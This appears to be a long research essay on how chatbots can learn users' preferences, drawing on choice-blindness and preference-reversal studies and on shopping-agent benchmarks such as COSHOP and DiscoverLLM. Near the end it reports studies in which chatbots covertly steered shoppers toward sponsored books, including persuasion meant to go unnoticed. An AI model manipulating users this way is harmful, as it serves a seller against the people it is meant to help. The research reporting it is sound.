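The researchers called this effect choice blindness, and studies in other settings have also found it. For *Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010), they ran a tasting stall in a supermarket and secretly swapped jams and teas. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, and no more than half even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In a field study, *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014), pedestrians identified someone in a line-up and researchers then presented a different person as their choice. At the time, 68.3% did not report the change, and 39.8% still did not report it in a questionnaire afterwards.

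The gap between those two percentages suggests that some people notice the switch and keep quiet, although others may only have realised when the questionnaire raised the possibility. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up as the explanation. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence from pupil size and behaviour that people can detect a switch without saying so. Interviewers have as much of a problem when people notice a switch and stay silent as when they miss it, because either way they end up explaining a choice they did not make.

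This is a risk in an ask-first chain, which relies on the tenant to correct mistakes in the brief. If the tenant asked for a friendly email and the brief calls for a firm one, they might approve the brief and even explain why firmness makes sense. They would probably notice the change more often than people comparing strangers' faces, since they have more at stake and can scroll up to check. But a fluent explanation would still be poor evidence that they wanted a firm email.

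### What people do know about their choices

The stocking study is weaker evidence against people's reports of their reasons than it seems. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that shoppers usually looked at the stockings from left to right. If a shopper compares each pair with the one before and prefers the later pair unless it seems worse, they will always choose the rightmost of four identical pairs. This shopper judges quality throughout, so "quality" is an honest account of the decision, and position matters only because it sets the order. Newell and Shanks compare the original interpretation to claiming that someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one was unconsciously influenced by the day of the week.

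*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly objects that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding. The distinction matters for a chatbot trying to find out a user's goal. The shoppers wrongly thought one pair of stockings was better, but they correctly told the interviewer what they wanted in a pair.

In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that the reliability of a report depends on what the interviewer asks for. People can usually report the thoughts they have while working on a task, or immediately afterwards. They cannot report influences they never noticed, and if an interviewer asks them to explain themselves, they tend to fill the gaps with guesses. Newell and Shanks likewise recommend asking as soon as possible about information the person used, with the same material in front of them. A chatbot could therefore ask the tenant what they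 are thinking as they compare two drafts, instead of asking later why they preferred one.

How people report their priorities also matters, because they may be able to recognise them even when they can't describe them well. Newell and Shanks describe a study in which 13 stockbrokers rated the importance of eight pieces of information for choosing stocks. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights implied by the brokers' decisions, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Family doctors did better in a study that used recognition. Ten months after making prescribing decisions about 130 invented patients, they looked at 12 charts, each showing how one doctor had weighed the facts. When they picked the three charts most like their own approach, their own was among them 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

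The strongest evidence for self-reports comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes. They then said how much each feature had mattered to them. The average correlation between these reported weights and the weights estimated from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two home studies and 0.57 in the film study. About half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations without them were still 0.75 and 0.82.

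Participants were also more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's view that people know no more about their reasons than an outsider could infer. Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the features, for example whether they had weighed them all or used a shortcut.

However, these participants had just made 100 similar choices using a list of features someone else had drawn up. A tenant deciding whether to risk the lease for three weeks' rent has probably never made that choice before and may not have thought of every relevant factor.

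### Whether to ask for reasons before a choice

Asking people to think about their reasons before they choose can lead them to choose worse, as Wilson and Schooler (1991) found in *Thinking too much*. In their first study, 49 students tasted five strawberry jams that experts had ranked by quality. Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The correlation between their ratings and the experts' ranking was 0.55 for students who had written about their subject and 0.11 for those who had analysed the jams. In a second study, of 243 students choosing courses, those who analysed their reasons also made choices that agreed less with expert opinion.

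Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people focus on reasons they can put into words. A student may find it easy to write that a jam is chunky, and then give chunkiness more weight than it had when they tasted the jam.

The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from a book by Newell and Shanks, lists some problems with the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before giving any reasons, so they may have mixed up the flavours. In an early version of the study, five students gave their reasons straight after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to prove much. Agreement with experts is also an odd measure of a preference, since a student can like a jam that experts think is bad.

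A later experiment by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) avoids this last problem by asking people how happy they were with their choice. Students picked a poster to take home. Compared with the others, those who first analysed their reasons tended to choose a different sort of poster and were less satisfied with it a few weeks later.

These findings don't show that people decide better without thinking. In *On making the right choice*, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) tested almost 400 participants and found no advantage from distraction. About 60% chose the best option, whether they had been distracted or had thought about the choice. The study was an attempt to replicate other researchers' claim that people choose better after a few minutes of distraction because the unconscious mind keeps working on the problem. In an early study of that effect, which used imaginary cars,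 60% of people chose the best car after solving puzzles, compared with 25% after thinking about the choice.

For questions about taste, the jam and poster results suggest that a chatbot that has written two drafts should probably ask which one the tenant prefers before it asks why. The results apply much less to the decision about the rent, because that depends on facts and consequences that the tenant can put into words.

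### Preferences that change with the question

Someone who can't explain a preference may at least be expected to state it consistently. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that many people do not. They asked students to choose between pairs of bets and later to put a price on each bet. One of their pairs was:

- Bet A: an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points, and otherwise a loss of 150.
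- Bet B: a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points, and otherwise a loss of 100.

Bet A is worth about 385 points on average (11/36 × 1,600 − 25/36 × 150), and Bet B is worth about 386. Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who chose Bet B all three times they offered him the pair. He then said he would sell the right to play Bet B for 400 points but wanted 550 for Bet A.

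Lichtenstein showed him how this could make him lose points. If he bought Bet A from her for 550 points, swapped it for Bet B, which he preferred, and sold Bet B back to her for 401, he would have no bet and 149 fewer points. She could then repeat the trades. He saw the problem and said he would lower the price "Just to make myself look rational," but he still wouldn't have been happy to sell Bet A for less than 400.

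In the first experiment, with 173 students and imaginary money, 73% reversed at every opportunity. Whenever they chose the safer bet of a pair, they later put a higher price on the riskier one. The opposite reversal was rare. When 14 students played for real money after careful instructions, six reversed every time and five sometimes did. The researchers pressed 11 of these students to resolve the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after an argument like the one above, and two refused to change any.

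In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) repeated the experiment in a Las Vegas casino with 44 players who used their own money. When players chose the safer of two favourable bets, they put a higher price on the riskier one 81% of the time. When they chose the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one 10% of the time.

Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversals to how people arrive at each answer. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and reduce it to allow for the risk, but not by enough. This makes the bet with the big prize look valuable. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point, and they give more weight to the chance of winning.

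Something similar could happen to the tenant, though these experiments don't test it. "How much of the rent do you want back?" asks for an answer in pounds, so the tenant may think mostly about money. "Would you rather have a refund or stay on good terms?" invites them to think about the lease. Repeating either question wouldn't reveal the difference. The student always priced Bet A higher but chose the other bet every time, so the conflict appeared only because the researchers had asked in both ways.

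In *The construction of preference* (1995), Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if equivalent ways of asking produce different rankings. The theory of constructed preferences is that people often have no existing ranking, so they work one out while answering, and the form of the question affects the result. This doesn't imply that people construct every preference while answering. The casino players would presumably all have preferred a bigger prize at the same odds, however they were asked.

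### Settled values and values worked out on the spot

In 1991, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff contrasted two assumptions an interviewer can make about a person's values. One is that the person already has an articulated value, meaning a ready answer to the specific question. The other is that the person has only basic values, such as fairness or security, and must work out what those values imply for that question.

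If the tenant already knows what they want, the chatbot should ask clearly and neutrally, then accept the answer. Anything more could confuse them or push them towards a different answer. If the tenant has only basic values to go on, a single neutral question is not enough, because they will answer with whatever comes to mind first. The chatbot has to help them think, for example by explaining what a refund might involve and asking how they would feel if the landlord refused.

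Both approaches can go wrong if the chatbot misjudges the tenant. It may record a first impression as a firm wish, or talk the tenant out of a clear one. Fischhoff thought people were most likely to have ready answers on familiar matters that are important to them, where they could learn from experience. The tenant has probably written enough messages to know how formal they like to be, but a dispute over rent is likely to be new to them.

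Helping people think also gives the interviewer more influence. *Measuring labile values*, a review of research on poorly formed preferences, warns that an interviewer can introduce random errors, systematic errors or unduly extreme judgements, but suggests there may be no substitute for working through the question with the person. Asking the question only once would not avoid this influence, because its wording could decide the answer.

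A chatbot could check whether a preference is settled by asking about an important choice twice, once as a price and once as a comparison. If the answers agree, it can stop there. If they conflict, it can show the tenant both and let them decide. It shouldn't press for consistency, because the student's remark about looking rational suggests that people can make their answers agree without changing what they want.

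### Which replies to trust

The earlier calculations showed that a question is worth nothing if the reply is too unreliable to change the AI's answer. The table below ranks five kinds of reply by how much trust they deserve. No study has compared them, so the order is a judgement based on experiments that measured different things. It assumes that the user faces an unfamiliar problem.

Questions about present facts come first because the person can often go and look. Past events come next because there may be a record, but memory is a poor guide to earlier opinions. In a 1970 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write essays against their own views, which changed those views. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, the people gave their new opinion and believed it had not changed. This is another reason to rely on the tenant's first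 message for their original goal.

In their research on affective forecasting, or how people predict their own feelings, Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people often overestimate how strongly and how long an event will affect them. For example, a tenant in a cold flat may expect to resent lost rent for months but forget about it by the time the flat is warm.

| What the question is about | Example for the tenant | How far to trust the reply | Main evidence |
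|---|---|---|---|
| Present facts | Is the heating off in every room? | High, if the person understands the question and can check | Mostly indirect: symptom chatbots diagnosed more accurately when they asked questions |
| Past events | When did you first tell the landlord? | Moderate, but lower for dates and former opinions | Barsky's review of memory for illness; Bem and McConnell's essay experiment |
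| Trade-offs | Would you take a smaller refund to stay on good terms? | High after many similar choices, low when the choice is new | Morris and colleagues; Lichtenstein and Slovic |
| Reasons | Why do you prefer the friendlier draft? | Moderate for what the person had in mind, low for influences they did not notice | Nisbett and Wilson; Johansson and colleagues; Newell and Shanks |
| Predictions of one's own liking | Will you be glad next month that you asked for the money? | Low for unfamiliar outcomes | Wilson and colleagues on posters; research on affective forecasting |

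## Shoppers who cannot yet say what they want

A question can't draw out a preference that doesn't exist yet. Someone buying hiking boots for the first time can give a size and a budget, but will probably have no idea how deep they want the lugs (the rubber blocks on the sole) to be. A good shop assistant would explain what lugs do, or bring out two pairs to compare.

In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) turned this observation into a model of a shopper called COPREF, short for co-constructed preferences. They object that people who build and test AI shopping agents usually assume an expert user, who can answer any question about what they want. COPREF builds on the older theory that people form many preferences while being asked about them, and describes which preferences a question can bring out and which need an example or an explanation.

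### Three turns with a boot buyer

COPREF describes a shopper by a preference state, the set of product features on which they have formed a view so far. The state starts small and grows during the conversation. How a feature is added depends on which of three types it is, a classification economists have used since the 1970s. For a search feature, such as size, a question is enough because the shopper already knows the answer. For an experience feature, the shopper needs examples because they will recognise what they like but can't describe it beforehand. For a credence feature, they need an explanation because they don't know enough to have a view. Few people could choose between viscose and lyocell, for instance, without first learning how the fabrics differ.

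If *S*ₜ is the preference state at turn *t*, the state after the agent's next message is

*S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ ∪ {features the message raises in a way that suits their type}

The symbol ∪ means the new features are added to the old ones. Questions can settle only search features, which examples and explanations can settle too.

The table follows a boot buyer through three turns, with invented details.

| | What the agent does | How the buyer responds | Preference state afterwards |
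|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Asks for brown boots in size 42 for under £150 | Size, price, colour |
| Turn 1 | Asks about ankle height, width and lug depth | Wants a high ankle after a sprain last year, but has no idea about the other two | Size, price, colour, ankle height |
| Turn 2 | Shows two boots and describes one as narrow and the other as wide | Realises that their usual shoes pinch, and wants a wide boot | Size, price, colour, ankle height, width |
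| Turn 3 | Explains that deep lugs grip mud and shallow ones suit hard paths | Walks mostly on wet hills, so wants deep lugs | Size, price, colour, ankle height, width, lug depth |

Two of the three questions in turn 1 didn't help, and the pictures in turn 2 wouldn't have helped either if the agent hadn't mentioned width.

A fuller state improves the search, since the agent can look only for what the buyer has told it. It also helps the buyer choose from the results. Suppose two of the five boots the agent recommends are brown, wide, high in the ankle and affordable, but one has deep lugs and the other has shallow ones. A buyer who missed turn 3 would have to guess between them. Participants in the Oxford trial had a similar problem when they failed to pick out the right illness after the chatbot had named it.

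### Ten questions about a sweater

Saracay and colleagues tested the three types on 25 people who imagined buying a sweater with the help of an AI agent. Only seven said they were very familiar with sweaters. Each person saw questions about ten features, including price, material, neckline and shoulder style. They could answer, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Those who asked for help got it and then saw the question again.

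Nobody answered all ten questions outright. Eleven people asked for both examples and explanations at some point, and the other 14 asked for only one or the other. People stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% after reading an explanation. They rarely asked for explanations, and when they did, it was mostly about shoulder style and whether the sweater had a belt or tie. Gender was the only feature that fell into the same type for everyone, so an agent can't rely on a fixed list of what needs explaining.

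The two percentages probably overstate the effect of the help. The researchers counted any written answer as a preference, and they had no comparison group that saw the question twice without help. Some people would presumably have typed something the second time just to finish the form. The study may also have missed people who needed help, because it treated "I don't care" as a settled preference. Someone who doesn't know that shoulder style affects how a sweater fits could easily choose that answer.

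Earlier research offers better evidence for showing shoppers examples. In *Preference-based Search using Example-Critiquing with Suggestions*, Viappiani, Faltings and Pu (2011) explain how a question can do harm when the user has no answer. They imagine a student who wants a cheap, unfurnished place within ten minutes of the university. A housing website asks whether she wants a room, a studio or an apartment. She has no preference, but she knows apartments are usually unfurnished, so she says apartment. The best place for her is an unfurnished studio five minutes away, but her answer pushes it down the list.

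Their alternative was to show people some options, let them criticise those, and include a few that differed from what they had asked for. Someone who asks for a cheap laptop with a long battery life may see only heavy machines and not think about weight until a light one appears. In a study with 40 people, adding these suggestions increased decision accuracy by up to 78%, for about the same effort. The researchers counted a decision as accurate if the person still wanted the same item after looking through everything available. This is a more demanding test than an answer on a form, because people could change their minds.

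### Whether the preference lasts

A person who writes "crew neck" after seeing six sweaters may not want a crew neck next week. Saracay and colleagues asked only once, so their study can't show whether the answers would stay the same over time.

There is some reason to doubt that preferences formed while making a choice will last. *The Transience of Constructed Preferences* (Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which 28 students imagined choosing between two jobs. One had a short commute and a private office, while the other had better pay and longer holidays. The students first rated these features before they knew about the jobs. Just after choosing, they rated the good points of their chosen job more highly than before and those of the rejected job less highly. A week later, their ratings were back to about where they had started. In a second experiment with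 82 students, the change faded within 15 minutes.

Students' ratings of how much each feature mattered returned less completely to their original levels. The weight they gave to their chosen job's drawbacks fell from 5.7 to 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 8, and was only 4.75 a week later. *The Elasticity of Preferences* reports a longer test, in which people repeated the same choice after six to eight weeks. By then their preferences had returned almost to their original levels, but they shifted again to support whichever option people chose the second time.

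These experiments concern preferences that shift to justify a decision, which is not quite what happens to the boot buyer. After the purchase, deep lugs will still grip mud and the buyer will still walk on wet hills, but the importance the buyer gives to grip, compared with saving £30, could easily slip back. An agent should therefore ask how much grip matters before the buyer has a favourite pair. Experience probably helps too. *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) describes a middle position, held by most researchers, that consumers construct their preferences while they are new to something. A buyer's third pair of boots should therefore need less explaining than the first.

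### Five models in a simulated shop

Saracay and colleagues built a benchmark called COSHOP to test whether AI agents give shoppers the right kind of help. It has 300 simulated shoppers, 100 each for clothes, films and books, each based on a real person's purchases or ratings. The shopper's target is the last item that person bought or rated highly, and the agent doesn't know what it is. Each shopper starts out knowing a few of their own preferences, about 4 out of 37 on average for clothes. The agent can talk to the shopper for up to five turns, then searches the catalogue alone and recommends five items. It succeeds only if the shopper picks the target from those five.

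The test covered five models: GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b. None scored above 56% in any of the three domains. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's results with three kinds of shopper and the best result any model achieved with COPREF shoppers.

| Share of shoppers who picked the target | Sonnet 4.6, all preferences given at the start | Sonnet 4.6, shopper can answer any question | Sonnet 4.6, COPREF shopper | Best of the five models, COPREF shopper |
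|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothes | 98% | 70% | 37% | 56% |
| Films | 92% | 51% | 35% | 46% |
| Books | 93% | 33% | 11% | 20% |

Sonnet's average fell from 94.3% with full preferences to 27.6% with COPREF shoppers. Nearly two thirds of that drop appears in the middle column, where the shoppers could answer any question. So most of the drop came from Sonnet not finding out enough in a short conversation, and unformed preferences lowered the score further. For films, two of the five models did slightly better with COPREF shoppers than with shoppers who could answer any question.

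The models typically asked six to ten questions per conversation, showed four to eight items, and explained nothing, even though their instructions described the three situations a shopper might be in and recommended explaining unfamiliar features. The instructions also told them to keep messages brief, while the program that read the messages was instructed to count an explanation only if it ran to at least a paragraph. A model that explained lugs in one good sentence might therefore have received no credit. All five models are also weaker than the best available in late 2026, and those stronger models may explain things more readily.

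Many of the questions were poor. A fifth of GPT-5.2's questions asked the shopper to confirm something they had already said. One shopper wanted a plain black T-shirt with no hood, pockets or lining. When the conversation turned to floral prints, GPT-5.2 asked one by one whether the shopper still wanted no pocket, no hood and no lining "for the floral version too". In 37% of its conversations, GPT-5.2 stopped after two turns and started searching.

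Two conversations with the same simulated shopper show what examples can add. The shopper began by asking for a simple A-line dress without a hood or pockets. The hidden target was a black cotton dress with a frilled collar, for under $40. Sonnet asked about occasion, colour, fabric and budget, and explained four fabrics when the shopper asked, but it ended the conversation without showing any dresses or finding the target. The shopper had said they weren't sure yet about price, but Sonnet wrote "No strong preference" in its final summary.

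In a longer version of the test, GPT-5.2 asked all 20 of its permitted questions before it looked at the catalogue. It then showed six dresses, giving the fabric and price of each and the neckline of all but one. The shopper said the necklines were wrong and asked for a collar, which had not come up before. The next search found the dress. Any ask-first chain could make Sonnet's mistake when it merges the replies into a brief. A user who says "I don't know yet" may need an example, while one who says "I don't mind" needs no follow-up.

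When the researchers replaced the agent's descriptions of items with complete ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's average success rose from 36% to 46%, and the shopper ended the conversation with views on 61% of the relevant features, up from 44%. The only other model they tried this with, gpt-oss-120b, improved by a similar amount. Both models scored lower in all three domains when they had access to the shopper's past purchases, so a record of what someone bought before may be a poor substitute for talking to them.

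### What the simulated shopper takes for granted

A person would not read complete descriptions the way a COPREF shopper does. The clothing catalogue has 77 features, and a simulated shopper can take in a list of them without getting bored. It also forms a view as soon as an item's description mentions a suitable feature, so some of the improvement follows from the rules of the simulation. In the Oxford results, simulated patients did much better than people, and their results hardly predicted where people would struggle, which is a reason for caution here.

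The way COSHOP assigns features to types is less convincing than the types themselves. The researchers compared the share of a customer's purchases that had a given property with the share of the catalogue that had it, without asking the original customers what they knew. Suppose 10% of the clothes in the catalogue are black. For a customer whose target is black, colour counts as a search feature if more than 20% of their purchases were black, a credence feature if 5% or fewer were, and an experience feature if the share was in between.

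This rule classifies some features oddly. An author's name counted as a credence feature for all 100 book shoppers, though readers can say whose books they like without being taught anything first. Whether a garment is waterproof counted as an experience feature for every clothes shopper to whom it applied, though most people can say whether they need that without seeing a coat. In the dress conversations, the shopper's budget also counted as an experience feature. COSHOP therefore probably makes questions look less useful than they are. The program that decided which features a question was about also tended to miss some, and its results matched human judgments on 74% of a sample of 50 questions.

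The hidden target is a bigger assumption, because a real buyer may have no single best boot in the catalogue and be happy with several. It does give the researchers a right answer to score against. On a measure that gives credit for similar items, Sonnet's clothes shoppers scored 87 out of 100 on average, compared with 68 for an item picked at random from a rough first search, so many of the failures were presumably close to the target.

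A COPREF shopper doesn't really construct preferences, because the target fixes every answer in advance. When the agent explains lug depth, the shopper always wants the target's depth. A single good explanation is always enough to settle the preference, which then never changes. Saracay and colleagues acknowledge that these last two simplifications make the shoppers easier to work with than real ones. *RealWorldShop* (2026), a later benchmark with more than three million products, tests agents on shoppers who revise their requirements during the conversation. One starts by asking for "something useful for my kitchen."

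### Training a model to show options

In *DiscoverLLM*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) went further and trained models to help users form their ideas. Their simulated user has a tree of wishes that run from vague to specific. For example, the wish for an essay in a "unique tone" might lead to "personal but composed", and then to something personally revealing but emotionally restrained. At first the user knows only the top of the tree, so asking what tone they want doesn't help, but a draft that is too emotional may make them realise that they want something personal. The model earns a point for each wish the user discovers and loses up to a point for a very long reply.

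The trained models learned to alternate between offering several options and working on one. CollabLLM, the earlier model that learned to ask questions by looking ahead in the conversation, did worse in the simulations because it mostly asked questions the user couldn't answer yet.

Kim and colleagues then had 75 people write a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of a small open model. Of those who used the trained version, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the original with instructions to help users work out what they wanted. Users of the trained version were also more satisfied with what they had written and finished sooner. The ratings favour the trained model only slightly. The percentages would fit three groups of 25 people, and if so, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person.

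The comments are more informative than the scores. People who used the version that had only instructions said it "wasted time" before starting, a common complaint about questions. The trained model impressed some people because it "anticipated what I was thinking". Others found its options overwhelming, and when one person asked it to adjust an idea, it deleted the idea entirely.

Kim and colleagues also found that people genuinely reversed an earlier wish in 4 of the 75 conversations, such as by switching from free verse to rhyme. So preferences seem fairly steady within a session. But the task took only about 15 minutes on average, and the researchers didn't ask the writers a week later whether they still liked their poems.

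### Helping someone decide, or deciding for them

An agent that helps people form preferences also has some power over which ones they form, because it decides whether to explain lug depth or weight, which boots to show, and in what order. A buyer who comes away wanting deep lugs may have learned something useful or may have been steered toward an expensive boot the shop wants to sell, and the buyer's reply would be the same in either case.

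COSHOP can't test for this because its shoppers adopt only the preferences that the target gives them. Kim and colleagues recognise the same gap in their simulation. Their model can bring out only what users are already inclined to want, but an assistant would have more influence over someone with no initial direction.

In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a shopping assistant built on GPT-4 asked people about their preferences while quietly steering them towards one of two products. The researchers concluded that such a chatbot can subtly sway demand. Its questions would have looked much like those of a helpful assistant.

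*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured the effect with 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book to keep. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would have picked one by chance.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine that listed them near the top | 22.4% |
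| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose them | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people without their noticing | 40.7% |

The two neutral systems did not differ significantly, so it was the instruction to persuade that moved people, not talking to a chatbot. The five models tested, each from a different company, followed that instruction about equally well. When the chatbot tried to persuade people without a label, fewer than one in four noticed any bias. Adding the label did not significantly reduce the chatbot's success.

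People who used the chatbots, including those the chatbots had steered, were happier with the experience than people who used the search engine. The two groups were about equally willing to give up a $1 bonus to keep their book. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. High ratings like those in the study by Kim and colleagues therefore can't show whether an agent has helped people find out what they want or talked them into something.

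Saying nothing also influences the choice, though. A buyer who never hears about lugs will still end up with some depth of lug, chosen by whoever ranked the search results. Similarly, a chatbot that never mentions a rent reduction to the tenant with the broken boiler, for fear of influencing them, has made the decision for them. An explanation leaves more of the decision to the user if it gives both sides and ties them to facts the user already knows, such as where they walk. "Deep lugs grip mud but wear faster on tarmac" does this, while "serious walkers choose deep lugs" just adds pressure. Examples can also be fair if they include a cheap boot that would meet the buyer's needs.

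A user can't easily check any of this from the conversation alone, because it depends on what the agent left out. Someone with access to the system could check more by changing which boots the agent shows first and seeing whether buyers' stated preferences change too. The test by Viappiani and colleagues would also help, because it lets people look through all the options and see whether they still want what they chose.

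## How answering questions changes the user's judgement

Clarifying questions can also affect how carefully people check the answer that follows. Someone who has just told a chatbot what they want may assume that it has handled everything else. Badly worded questions can change what people remember, which affects the facts they give the chatbot.

### Two questions, then a faulty answer

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use a chatbot to make everyday decisions, such as renting a flat or planning a night in New York. Each person worked through three of six scenarios. Each scenario had three parts, each combining a fixed requirement with a personal preference. When buying a smart lock, for example, people needed it installed within a week but could choose whether to fit it themselves or have someone do it.

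Half the participants received an answer straight away. The chatbot first asked the others about their preferences for two of the three parts, then followed their choices in its answer. For any part it had not asked about, it picked one of the two options at random.

The researchers prepared all the answers in advance so they could include deliberate mistakes. Each person saw one answer that met every requirement and two that each broke one. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock themselves might read that doing so would cost nothing, but that the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements appeared beside the conversation, so people could find the mistake by comparing the two. They then either accepted the answer unchanged or selected the parts they wanted changed and wrote a request to the chatbot.

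| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted unchanged: all answers | 46% | 60% |
| Accepted unchanged: correct answers | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted unchanged: faulty answers | 39% | 52% |
| Named the fault in a faulty answer | 38% | 30% |
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

All these differences are statistically significant except the one for naming the fault (p = 0.14). People who had answered questions also felt that the chatbot understood their needs better, and felt less need to double-check its answers. But their general trust in it did not differ significantly, so researchers who asked only about trust would have missed the change.

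The review times slightly overstate how careless people were. They exclude the time people spent on the questions, and someone who has already thought about two of the three topics can presumably read the answer faster.

With questions, people became more willing to accept any answer, but no worse at telling good answers from bad ones. They accepted correct answers more often than faulty ones, by 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. The harm from accepting more answers depends on how many are wrong, and in the experiment two thirds were. If only 10 of every 100 answers were faulty and people accepted correct and faulty answers at the same rates as in the experiment, then without questions they would accept about 55 of the 90 correct answers and 4 of the 10 faulty ones. With questions, they would accept about 68 and 5. Accepting one more faulty answer along with 13 more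 correct ones is reasonable for someone buying earbuds, but perhaps not for someone choosing a medicine.

### Being understood, or getting what you like

People who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault was in a part the chatbot had asked about, and 43% when the fault was in the part it had not asked about. People who got no questions accepted 39%, so most of the extra acceptance came from the topics the questions had covered.

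The same could happen to the tenant with the broken boiler. Suppose the tenant mentions working on weekdays, and the chatbot asks whether the landlord should send his own engineer or let the tenant book one. The tenant chooses the landlord's engineer, and the chatbot writes an email requesting this but saying that any weekday would suit. Seeing their choice in the email, the tenant may not notice that it offers days when they are at work.

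Zheng and colleagues explain this with grounding, the way people in a conversation establish that they understand each other well enough to carry on. When a chatbot asks about the installation and then reflects the user's reply in its answer, the topic feels settled, even though the exchange shows only that the chatbot understood a preference, not that it checked the deadline.

A simpler explanation is that answers given after questions suited people better, so people were right to accept them more often. This must be partly right, because people who had answered questions asked for a different option as a matter of taste after 11% of answers, compared with 19% for the others. Taste could also explain some of the difference for faulty answers, because someone who had not been asked questions might reject an answer for offering the wrong sort of lock and never notice the late bracket. For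 faulty answers, requests based on taste were about seven percentage points rarer after questions, and requests that named the fault were about eight points rarer. Some requests mentioned both, but taste could plausibly account for around half of the gap in acceptance.

This explanation accounts for much less of the difference between topics, because people were failing to point out real mistakes on the topics they had discussed. When the fault was in a part the chatbot had asked about, people named it in 23% of their requests to the chatbot, counting those who wrote nothing as not naming it. When the fault was elsewhere, they named it in 37%. This difference was significant, but requests based on taste differed by only four points. Liking the idea of fitting your own lock is also no reason to accept a bracket that arrives after the deadline.

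That still doesn't prove that being asked made participants accept more faults. People may read a paragraph less carefully when it matches their taste, whether or not anyone asked about it, and Zheng and colleagues say they can't separate the two explanations with their data. A clearer test would record everyone's tastes, then a week later question only half the participants just before giving everyone answers that fit those tastes. If both halves accepted the same number of faults, the cause would be the fit, and a chatbot that guessed preferences from a user's history could cause the same problem without asking anything.

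The decisions were imaginary, and people with their own money at stake might check more carefully. But they would also have to remember their requirements, whereas the participants could read theirs on the screen. The planted mistakes were also of a fairly noticeable kind. In a pilot study with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one identified an error that contradicted the chatbot's sources.

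### Getting people to check the answer

Restating the user's requirements beside the answer was not enough by itself to stop participants in this experiment from accepting faulty answers. Those who had answered questions still accepted more than half of them. Because every participant had the list of requirements, the experiment can't show whether it helped.

A system can go further and check each requirement itself. In *U-Define*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a planning tool that lets users mark each requirement as hard, such as "include vegetarian options", or soft, such as a relaxing pace. The tool checks hard requirements with a formal method that examines every course the plan could take, and uses a language model to judge the soft ones. It then shows the user whether the plan meets each requirement.

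Twelve people used the tool to plan an event or a trip, with and without these features. With the features, they needed fewer rounds of corrections and were more satisfied. However, each formal check took about three minutes and sometimes misread a requirement or missed a violation, which frustrated six participants. Lee and colleagues did not measure how often people accepted a faulty plan. That could become more likely when the tool wrongly reports that a requirement is met, because the user then has no reason to check it.

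Showing evidence does not guarantee better judgement either. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that places evidence next to each claim in an AI's answer to a research question. With this interface, people trusted the AI less but did not edit its answers much more. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people's behaviour changed but their trust did not. Because trust and behaviour can change separately, a test of any remedy needs to count the mistakes people leave uncorrected.

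In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted mistake. One group first had to say what the AI had assumed in one step of its plan. A second group had to say what would happen if a key step changed or failed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

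People who thought about assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, significantly fewer than people who considered a changed step. But neither group differed significantly from people who got no prompt. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, linked the assumptions prompt to less accurate feedback than no prompt. The paper's advice to use the assumptions prompt therefore rests mainly on the fact that it did better than the changed-step prompt. Participants found the changed-step prompt more helpful, so their opinions would have been a poor guide to which prompt worked better.

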